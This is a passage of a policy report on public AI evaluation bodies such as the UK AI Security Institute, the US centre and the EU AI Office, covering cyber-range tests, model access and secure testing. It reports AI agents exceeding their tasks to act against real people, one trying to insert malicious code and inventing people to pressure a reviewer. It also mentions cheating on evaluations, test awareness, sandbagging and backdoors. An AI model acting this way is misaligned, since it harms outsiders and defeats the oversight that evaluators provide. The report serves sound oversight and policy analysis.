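A supporter of expert panels could reply that medicines and nuclear safety once lacked good methods too. Until 1962, US law required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress changed the law after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA then had to decide what to do about the drugs it had already approved, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. In the late 1960s, about 180 outside experts on 30 panels assessed more than 3,000 drugs. Good trials often didn't exist, so the experts also used their own judgement. The FDA later removed many ineffective drugs from the market.

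Nuclear methods took even longer. Engineers produced the first large study of the probability of US reactor accidents in 1975. In 2019 the nuclear industry published its guide to a newer method that bases much of the safety case on such probabilities, and the NRC endorsed the guide in 2020. The Kemmerer application was the first for a power reactor to use the method, and in 2025 the advisory committee judged that use acceptable for the construction permit.

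This history is a good argument against waiting for perfect tests before appointing a panel. Experts can be useful while methods are immature and can help improve those methods, which is already one of the EU panel's tasks. But the 1962 law made companies produce evidence of effectiveness before selling a new drug, which no panel could have done alone. Thousands of applications then gave the FDA practice in judging trials. The drugs also stayed the same long enough for regulators to learn from their mistakes.

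AI evaluators could develop good methods much faster than medicine did, if they had enough staff and access, because their experiments take less time. Patients in the aducanumab trials took the drug or a placebo for up to 18 months, while METR can in theory finish all its runs on a model in a day. Researchers who disagree about a scoring rule can try several in the same week. Individual tests will go out of date as models improve, so the methods worth agreeing on are those that carry over to new tests, such as how to score cheating, how much elicitation to do before reporting that a model failed, and which version of the model to use.

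A part-time panel could do much of that work, which takes careful argument and doesn't have to be finished in the four weeks before a release. The AI Office could ask three members to draft a scoring rule, have its contractors test it on several existing models, and bring the results to the full panel. If evaluators and developers accepted the rule before the next model arrived, nobody could choose the most convenient score afterwards.

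The AI Office could also avoid the FDA's mistake over aducanumab with little extra work. When it asks the panel for an opinion, it could let members add their own questions. It could publish its reasons whenever it closes an alert, decides against the panel's advice, or decides on grounds the panel hadn't considered, leaving out trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

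## What national AI institutes do with permanent staff

The US reactor committee can work part-time because the NRC's engineers do the long review first. For AI models, the nearest equivalent to those engineers is the staff of a national AI institute, who build and run tests all year. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* calls these institutes the first global institutional model for AI governance. They differ greatly in size, however. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, while the French one mainly coordinates existing laboratories.

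### How the British institute grew

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make good policy on it. According to the institute's posts, it took on 23 researchers in the months before February 2024, had a technical team of more than 30 by May, and employed about 250 people, 90 of them technical, in August 2025. AISI's website now says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

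A hundred full-time staff provide about 22,000 working days a year, 18 to 37 times the estimate for the EU's scientific panel. Independent testing in four risk areas would take about a quarter of that time, leaving the rest for research.

The other 160 people in the August 2025 figure presumably included managers, policy advisers, security officers and people who deal with companies and foreign governments. At the same ratio, a new institute would need about 70 staff in total, including the 25 testers, test writers and engineers estimated earlier. A body that only tests models would probably need fewer, because AISI also gives grants and helps run international projects. For example, AISI provided the secretariat for the first *International AI Safety Report*, so even that panel of part-time experts relied on permanent staff.

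AISI's budget appears to be about $80 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the American institute's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute criticised AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses and could endanger the defence systems that use them. With the new name, the government also narrowed the institute's stated purpose. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a minister describing its work to the House of Lords that October listed cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and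 autonomous systems. That list leaves out most of what the EU calls sociotechnical risks, though AISI has continued to study how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters.

### Tools that other evaluators can use

AISI had to build its tests before it could test models quickly. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that the institute evaluated 16 models and spent thousands of hours on the test suites.

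AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in April 2024. Inspect handles the parts that almost every evaluation shares: it sends prompts, gives the model tools, runs multi-turn conversations and can have another model grade the answers. Anyone can use it for free. AISI has since added software for isolating agents during tests, running experiments on how to control them and searching the transcripts afterwards.

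Optstop, one of the newer tools, decides how many times to repeat a test. Suppose a model solves one task in all ten attempts and another in five out of ten. More attempts at the second task would reduce uncertainty much more than further attempts at the first. Optstop therefore keeps running the tasks with uncertain results and stops the others. For a small government team with a fixed computing budget, this may be more useful than another set of public test questions.

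### Breaking into Zero Energy

UK AISI's best-known work is on hacking, and much of it uses cyber ranges, practice networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company with weak defences. In the same round of tests, AISI found that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, so AISI needed harder tests.

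Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range AISI has built so far. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has three separate parts for offices, management and research, each with its own system of Windows accounts. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, runs automatic protection on its machines and reserves a special workstation for administrators. Unlike most earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted chain of weaknesses for the model to find.

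Each model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no password for it. AISI told the model only its goal, which was to recover the password hash of the research section's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability is still somewhat uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

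| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

At those prices, the 23 successful runs cost less than $7,000. Most of the money must have gone to the specialists who designed the network, checked it and worked out what the models had done.

AISI described several weaknesses in its test. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions should be harder to misuse. Nobody was watching the network, whereas a large company might have a security team that noticed an intruder within 15 hours. Some Windows protections for stored login secrets were off because they worked badly in a simulation, which may matter because the target was a login secret. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network and skip the outer machines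 they were supposed to break into first. The network had no cloud services and no old equipment, which is true of few real organisations.

Some of these weaknesses made the task easier than a real attack, but others may have made the models look less capable than they are. AISI thought better software around the model, a larger budget or a human partner could each improve the results. The safest conclusion is that these models can get through a well-configured network on their own when nobody is actively defending it. That is already a large change since April, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls a rapid advance.

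### How far open models trail

The second evaluation compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The difference matters for safety because a developer can watch how people use a closed model, ban users and withdraw it. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in two ways. In the first, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from problems for a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones for someone with over ten years' experience. It then found the closed model with the most similar score and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June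 2026 and matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second measurement used The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. Together the two measurements give a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

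AISI was less confident in the range result because it had fewer ranges than short tasks to test on. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' full capabilities, so the true gap may be a little smaller. The difference in price makes the finding more worrying. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A criminal with $100 could pay for eight attempts with Opus 4.5 or more than 350 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

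The American institute, then called CAISI, measured the same DeepSeek model and put it about eight months behind the frontier, a larger gap than the British institute found (CAISI, 2026). The two results are compatible, because the American figure combines five subjects and the British one covers only hacking. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare should therefore ask about a particular danger and be wary of a single figure for the whole field.

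Zero Energy makes the question urgent. GPT-6 Astra was available for testing by late September 2026, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, one that can break into such a network should appear by the end of April 2027. This is more a planning assumption than a forecast, because AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the sudden jumps that closed models made in the spring. It can still help a hospital decide whether to replace its old servers this winter or next.

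### What a reader of documents would have missed

A panel could not have learned any of this from the developers' own reports. No expert could have told from OpenAI's account of its hacking tests whether the model would get through a network OpenAI had never built.

A panel would have had even more trouble measuring the gap between open and closed models. AISI gave models from four companies the same tasks and limits, whereas developers choose different tests and give their models different amounts of computing power, which changes the results. Another AISI study in 2026 found that raising the limit on computing power changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. The comparison with 2025 also depended on internal results that AISI hadn't published, so no outside reader could have discovered that the gap was shrinking.

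Some questions need an experiment because no existing records contain the answer. In October 2026, AISI reported on open models that work with proteins. Developers can leave dangerous data out of these models' training material, and AISI found that this worked well and did little damage to other abilities. But experiments with further training showed that it could sometimes restore what the filtering had removed.

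Document review would work better for detecting cheating. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A panel member with only the scores would have missed this, but one with the transcripts and a few days to read them could have caught some of it. Experts can also review an institute's work, not just a developer's. An outside specialist reading AISI's account of Zero Energy would probably want to know how many of the 23 successful runs used the mistake in the router, and what happened in the others. AISI's own staff built the range, so a second opinion from people who didn't would be useful.

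### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published the next day, gives their judgement on where the field is heading, which is a different kind of work from a cyber range.

Burnham read parts of the directors' letter to a committee of MPs, and Byrne, a committee member, posted the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any people involved. Their main conclusion, about which they were also highly uncertain, was that AI's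 capabilities could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if development continued on its present path. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence suggests they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

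Burnham told the MPs that AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript this is his own comment between two quotations, but The Straits Times attributed it to the letter, which made the letter's warning sound a little stronger. Scientific advisers can expect similar errors in reports of their own advice, which is a good reason to publish the full text at once, as the government did.

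The letter immediately prompted Burnham to set out four principles that he wants to take to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. They are that people should stay in control of AI at every level, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and that AI should serve the public good. He suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, which would be embedded evaluation.

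A part-time panel could have written a similar letter, because the conclusion is a forecast and none of the passages Burnham read out reports a test result. But two directors could send it on a Sunday and have the Prime Minister quote it on the Monday, while the EU's panel would need 31 votes to send an alert to the AI Office. The directors' staff had also watched successive models get through increasingly difficult networks, which probably made ministers take the directors more seriously. However, a letter from two officials represents fewer views than a text that 60 experts from different countries have debated. A prime minister acting on such an uncertain forecast would benefit from having both.

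### The American institute

The US institute started from a similar position. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department, and the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. In late 2024, the US and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the two governments published the results.

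In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mandate, telling it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The centre's published work in 2026 fits that mandate. It reported on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and GLM-5.2 in July, and later in July it joined AISI in a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report also covers the developer's revenue and stock market value, which have little bearing on safety but might interest a government worried about foreign competition.

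By October 2026 the centre had its current name, CAISSI. If each employee cost $250,000, including overheads, its $10 million a year would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

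On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that the centre had struggled to coordinate with the Commerce Department and that its leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, so the exact arrangement is uncertain, but outsiders can see that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing.

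Critics told the Associated Press (AP) they feared the White House might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, both of which OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give it. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but said that President Trump had formally set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

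The argument for moving the centre closer to the White House has some force. A finding is useful only if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Nobody has produced evidence that officials altered a result, but outsiders can't tell whether they did if the centre publishes nothing. The council of advisers can't make up for this unless it gets the unpublished results. Without them, it will depend on what companies have disclosed. The lack of publication seems a worse problem than the new reporting line, and requiring the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time would do much to solve both.

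### Smaller institutes and their network

Most other national institutes are closer in size to the American one. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years when it opened in November 2024. Singapore's is part of a university research centre with about S$10 million a year. Each has roughly US$7 million or $8 million a year, about a tenth of the British budget. South Korea placed its institute inside a state electronics laboratory and planned for about 30 staff. Japan's opened in February 2024 within a government IT agency and had a few dozen people in 2025. France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, rather than being a new organisation. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute in late 2025.

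Britain and the United States have the clearest public record of testing models before release. The smaller institutes seem to have worked mostly on models already available, and on shared methods. Several took part in a joint exercise in 2025 that tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information, commit fraud or help with cyberattacks. The institutes' international network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on best practice. AISI has separate agreements with Canada, France, Germany and Australia.

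Proper testing in one risk area takes nine or ten people, so it would be a mistake for an institute with 30 staff to copy AISI on a small scale. It could cover one or perhaps two areas well and rely on partners for the others. It could also choose work that the large institutes are badly placed to do. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean or Malay, and testers in Seoul or Singapore are more likely to notice. This division of labour would depend on partners continuing to share their results, so Washington's silence is a problem for other governments too.

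### Skill without power

AISI can't order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them.

Pressure for regulation has grown. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, MPs asked the government in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. He thinks the dangers behind that promise were hypothetical at the time but that models like Mythos have now made them real. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the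 institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation get louder.

Those who want to keep AISI as it is can reply that companies share more with a research partner than with a regulator. OpenAI let AISI test two of the most capable models in the world with their safeguards off, although no law required this. AISI's staff have also looked for weak points in the internal systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models, by attacking those systems. A company would hesitate to invite such attacks if each weak point could lead to a fine.

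This is a good argument against letting AISI impose fines, but a weaker one against giving it a legal right to test models. The two powers can be separate. Britain's air accident investigators don't punish anyone, and a different body regulates the airlines, but the law lets them examine wreckage whether or not the airline agrees. AISI has no such right, and in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. So far, Zero Energy results have been published only for OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other companies' models later, but for now a British minister can't tell from this test whether the newest Claude or Gemini is equally good at breaking into networks.

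If AISI had a legal right to test models, some companies would probably give it only what the law required and stop offering the informal help that makes elicitation work. But the most cooperative companies need a legal duty least, and a voluntary system works worst with a company that has something to hide. Britain could therefore give AISI a right of access to models above a certain level of capability, leave penalties to a regulator, and keep the voluntary partnerships for research that goes further.

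AISI would also need to answer for how it used such a right. It is part of a government department, but Parliament has sometimes found it hard to reach. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. During that time AISI had its own safety failure, when agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests until the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI disclosed the incident itself, but it could become less open under another government. Burnham chose to publish the directors' letter, but a prime minister who disliked its conclusion might have kept it private. The EU's rules require its panel's opinions to be published, with exceptions for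 secrets. The same requirement should apply to AISI's main findings, especially when they are inconvenient for the government that pays for them.

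## Getting access to models and testing them safely

AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy because OpenAI supplied the model with its safeguards switched off. With an ordinary subscription, AISI would probably have learned only that the model refuses to break into networks. Deeper access lets an evaluator learn much more, but a model without safeguards is also more dangerous to test.

### From a public account to the company's records

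Suppose an evaluator with only a public account asks a new model how to grow a dangerous virus, and it refuses. She can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or is only refusing to. Limits on the number of questions per customer may also stop her from repeating the test often enough to trust the result. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model is already on sale by the time evaluators can test it through a public account.

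An evaluator can find out what information a model can provide by testing a version without safeguards. Developers usually protect a model both by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running separate filters, called classifiers, to check questions and answers. If the evaluator can switch these safeguards off one at a time, she can also see which ones block harmful answers. If a model gives excellent virology advice as soon as one filter is off, the developer is relying heavily on that filter to block it.

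The model's reasoning text can explain a poor score. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, though customers may see only a summary. The full text might show an evaluator that the model made a mistake in the biology, or that it decided not to try. Finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, because Claude Opus 4.6 could apparently recognise a test without writing that it had.

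Even then she sees only what the model happens to write. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, she needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The developer can shorten the search by sharing log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. For a question with a one-word answer, she could read the 1% directly. The developer can also let her train the model further on her own data, which may bring out an ability that prompting alone doesn't reveal. Charnock and colleagues call these kinds of access grey-box and think frontier developers could offer them today without much security risk.

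White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An evaluator can then watch the model's internal activity while it answers, change that activity, and see whether a hidden ability appears. This probably gives the best chance of catching a model that underperforms on purpose or has a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour. According to Charnock and colleagues, backdoors are very hard to find from questions and answers alone, even with all the training data. But they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for these methods comes from open models.

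Internal records can reveal things that no test of the model can. They might show that the company ran 20 tests and published the best five, or that its filters let a lot of virology into the training data. Companies can disclose very different amounts of this information. OpenAI once assured METR that OpenAI's internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. That is reassuring if true, but it gives METR nothing to check. Full reports and transcripts would let an outsider spot a badly designed test.

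Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators access. Log-probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge between them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Their study for the British defence think tank RUSI had support from Google, which has an interest in the answer. Still, the rating seems right, because someone who can change a model can remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators a controlled connection.

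Hurel and colleagues took their three levels of access from Charnock and colleagues, but the two papers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues put the full reasoning text and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, in the lowest level. Hurel and colleagues put both in the middle one. A government that negotiated "level 1 access" might find that it couldn't read the model's reasoning, so it would do better to list every item it wants.

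That list should include time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, far short of the EU code's 20 business days. In a week, a team of three could do at most 15 person-days of work, a quarter of the 60 assumed earlier for one risk area. Deeper access would help little on that schedule because evaluators wouldn't have time to use it. If testing starts earlier, though, the company may still be changing the model and could release something different from what the evaluators tested.

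### The EU's legal right and Britain's goodwill

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers and to access their models to evaluate them. Stan reports that a company that doesn't comply risks a fine.

Before August, the EU depended on companies to offer access to their models. Anthropic, for example, offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. That could help ENISA prepare Europe's defences, but the offer was not an evaluation. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen said access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August.

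The scope of the new power is open to dispute. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, so a developer could offer a plain connection to the model and dispute any request for more. The power may also be weaker before a model's release, when the Act's exemption for testing generally applies. The AI Office's publicly known requests so far have been for information, so its first demand for a model without safeguards will be a better test of the law.

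AISI has no legal right to access models, but developers have voluntarily given it a great deal of access. OpenAI and Anthropic have let AISI and its American counterpart examine several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. AISI seems content with this arrangement. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

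The White House had already interrupted the arrangement in late September, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

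The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British government early access without upsetting the administration (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, measured from the first press report to the Telegraph's, so the actual gap may have been somewhat longer or shorter.

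The 17-day delay included 12 working days, more than half of the time the EU code allows for an evaluation. A model could easily have gone on sale in Britain before AISI had finished testing it. Nobody outside the US government could have planned around the delay. The American framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August without publishing it.

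A British law giving AISI a right of access might have helped. It couldn't have forced an American company to defy an order from its own government, but the White House only made a request, and a legal duty in Britain would have given the company a good reason to decline. Without that duty, a company that wants good relations with Washington has little reason to refuse. The EU's legal power gives it some protection against the same kind of request.

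Cavanaugh and Camilleri, by contrast, think AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should put more effort into work that doesn't need it, such as helping British testing companies to grow and researching ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. This is a sensible precaution. But a minister who wants to know whether next month's model can hack into a hospital's computer systems needs someone to test that model, and better testing companies would have the same difficulty getting access to it.

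### When agents under test acted against real people

An evaluator that obtains a model without safeguards has to contain it. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

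Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35. That difference is a poor basis for ranking the two models, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond it. The mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour, because some of the agents that misbehaved had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

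AISI had deliberately left the internet open. No agent broke out of its sandbox, and a stronger sandbox alone wouldn't have prevented the incident. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because that instruction hadn't seemed necessary before.

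The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI responded quickly, stopping every run and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. But it may have taken up to three days to notice the behaviour, because it relied on general security monitoring and nobody was watching the runs live. AISI disclosed the incident in August and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

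AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its testing in the week of 1 October, with help from the NCSC. By then, it had required staff to justify giving agents internet access, added finer controls on what agents can reach, and introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also reconsidered how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable agent may try to exceed its task, and added checks that agents can solve each task as intended.

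One of the world's best-staffed public evaluators, with support from a national cybersecurity agency, needed about two months to make its riskiest tests safe enough to resume. For part of that time, the White House request was also in force. A government that relies on a single testing body should have an agreement with a second one before testing is interrupted.

The Australian government has drawn similar conclusions. Its guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), tells organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it only temporary login details that staff can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI should tell its agents to leave real people alone, but an agent may ignore that instruction to finish its task, so the other controls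 have to work even if it does.

### What a professor would need

Much of this is beyond a part-time expert working from a university office. The table shows how much of it she needs for each type of work. Its requirements draw on the controls recommended by Hurel and colleagues and in the Australian guidance.

| The expert's work | What she needs | Who has to support her |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and internal records | Security screening, and a room or computer that prevents copying | Someone to manage the documents |
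| Questioning a model without safeguards | The same, plus a temporary account and recorded sessions | Security staff who review the sessions |
| Running agents with tools | A sealed test network, live monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown | Engineers, and someone on watch for the whole run |
| Studying the model's internal activity | A controlled connection to the developer's servers, or a visit | Engineers and the developer's own staff |

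A good university could probably arrange the reading, but running agents is much harder. The successful Zero Energy runs typically took more than 15 hours, and a professor who starts a test on Friday afternoon can't watch it all weekend. The university's security team may be competent, but it has thousands of students to look after and no particular reason to recognise an AI agent's traffic.

Part-time work adds its own risk, because nobody is likely to notice when someone else starts using an account that a panel member opens only four times a year. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen login details and access that outlasts its purpose make every other danger worse, at every level of access. Panel members' access should therefore expire automatically at the end of each task, even if renewing it is a nuisance. The Hurel study covered private evaluators and independent researchers, not government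 regulators, but the same precaution makes sense for a regulator's advisers.

Equipping 60 offices in about 30 countries would be wasteful, so the obvious alternative is a shared secure facility. The AI Office could run one with the Joint Research Centre, and members could visit for a few days or direct its staff remotely. Permanent engineers would maintain the test network and handle the models.

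The facility's biggest continuing cost would probably be staff. A year has 8,760 hours, and one full-time person working eight hours a day covers about 1,760 of them, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes five full-time equivalents. If the facility ran agents for only 12 weeks a year, it would need little more than one full-time equivalent. Automatic monitoring could reduce this further, though someone would still have to be awake to respond to alarms.

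A shared facility would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services if it stored the weights of several companies' models. It should connect to models on the developers' servers wherever possible, which would make companies less reluctant to cooperate. The connection would need its own protection, and a developer could cut it off, so the AI Office should agree on the terms with developers in advance and be ready to use its legal powers.

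The facility also wouldn't give panel members a right to use the models. The panel's own procedure for requesting information covers only documents, so the AI Office would have to obtain the model and appoint members to evaluate it under Article 92. The facility wouldn't give them more time either. A member with ten days a year who spends two on travel and one on security training has seven left.

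The EU should begin with a secure reading room and a few managed computers. These need no test network and would let biologists and security experts examine full transcripts fairly soon. The facility could add agent tests once it has permanent staff to run them and watch the agents overnight.

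## Buying evaluation from outside specialists

A regulator that is short of testers can pay outside specialists to do some of the testing. In the EU, the buyer normally publishes what it needs, organisations bid, and the buyer compares the bids on price and quality. It can divide a large contract into lots, so a biology group doesn't have to bid for hacking work too.

### Six lots for €9.08 million

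The AI Office divided its tender into six lots, averaging about €1.5 million each. Five match the risk areas listed earlier, from CBRN to sociotechnical risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the contractors for these lots have to hold workshops on how the harm could happen, build evaluation tools, write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, and watch for new risks. The sixth lot funds software and infrastructure to run AI agents through many different tests.

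FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, the group will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, then fit tests to those scenarios and assess frontier models. SecureBio will supply existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats those don't cover, and measure how well human experts do. The human baselines could be especially valuable because they are expensive to produce.

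METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, won contracts on loss of control in late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. EquiStamp and FAR.AI each work on two of the lots. Few organisations can do this work, so a buyer will keep dealing with the same ones.

Buying evaluations also takes time. The tender had not yet opened in about May 2025, and FAR.AI announced in February 2026 that it had won. At 12 major releases a year, developers would release nine models in those nine months. A regulator therefore needs contracts in place before a worrying model appears, so that it can call on testers at short notice.

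### What the money covers

If all six lots run for three years, as the CBRN one does, the budget is about €3 million a year. At €200,000 a year per full-time specialist, including overheads, that pays for 15 people and leaves nothing for computing power. Independent testing in four risk areas would take about 25 people, and the contractors also have to cover a fifth area and a software system.

The gap looks larger in a single lot. An average lot has about €500,000 a year, enough for two or three people, but testing one area properly takes nine or ten. The human baseline priced earlier would use roughly a quarter of the lot's annual budget.

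Contractors can make the budget go further because they already have tests and trained staff, and SecureBio can spread some of its costs over several customers. Even so, the budget is too small to buy a full evaluation of every major model in every area. Britain's AISI spends more than 20 times as much a year. The budget could buy good tools and some expert testing, with AI Office staff running the tools between the contractors' visits.

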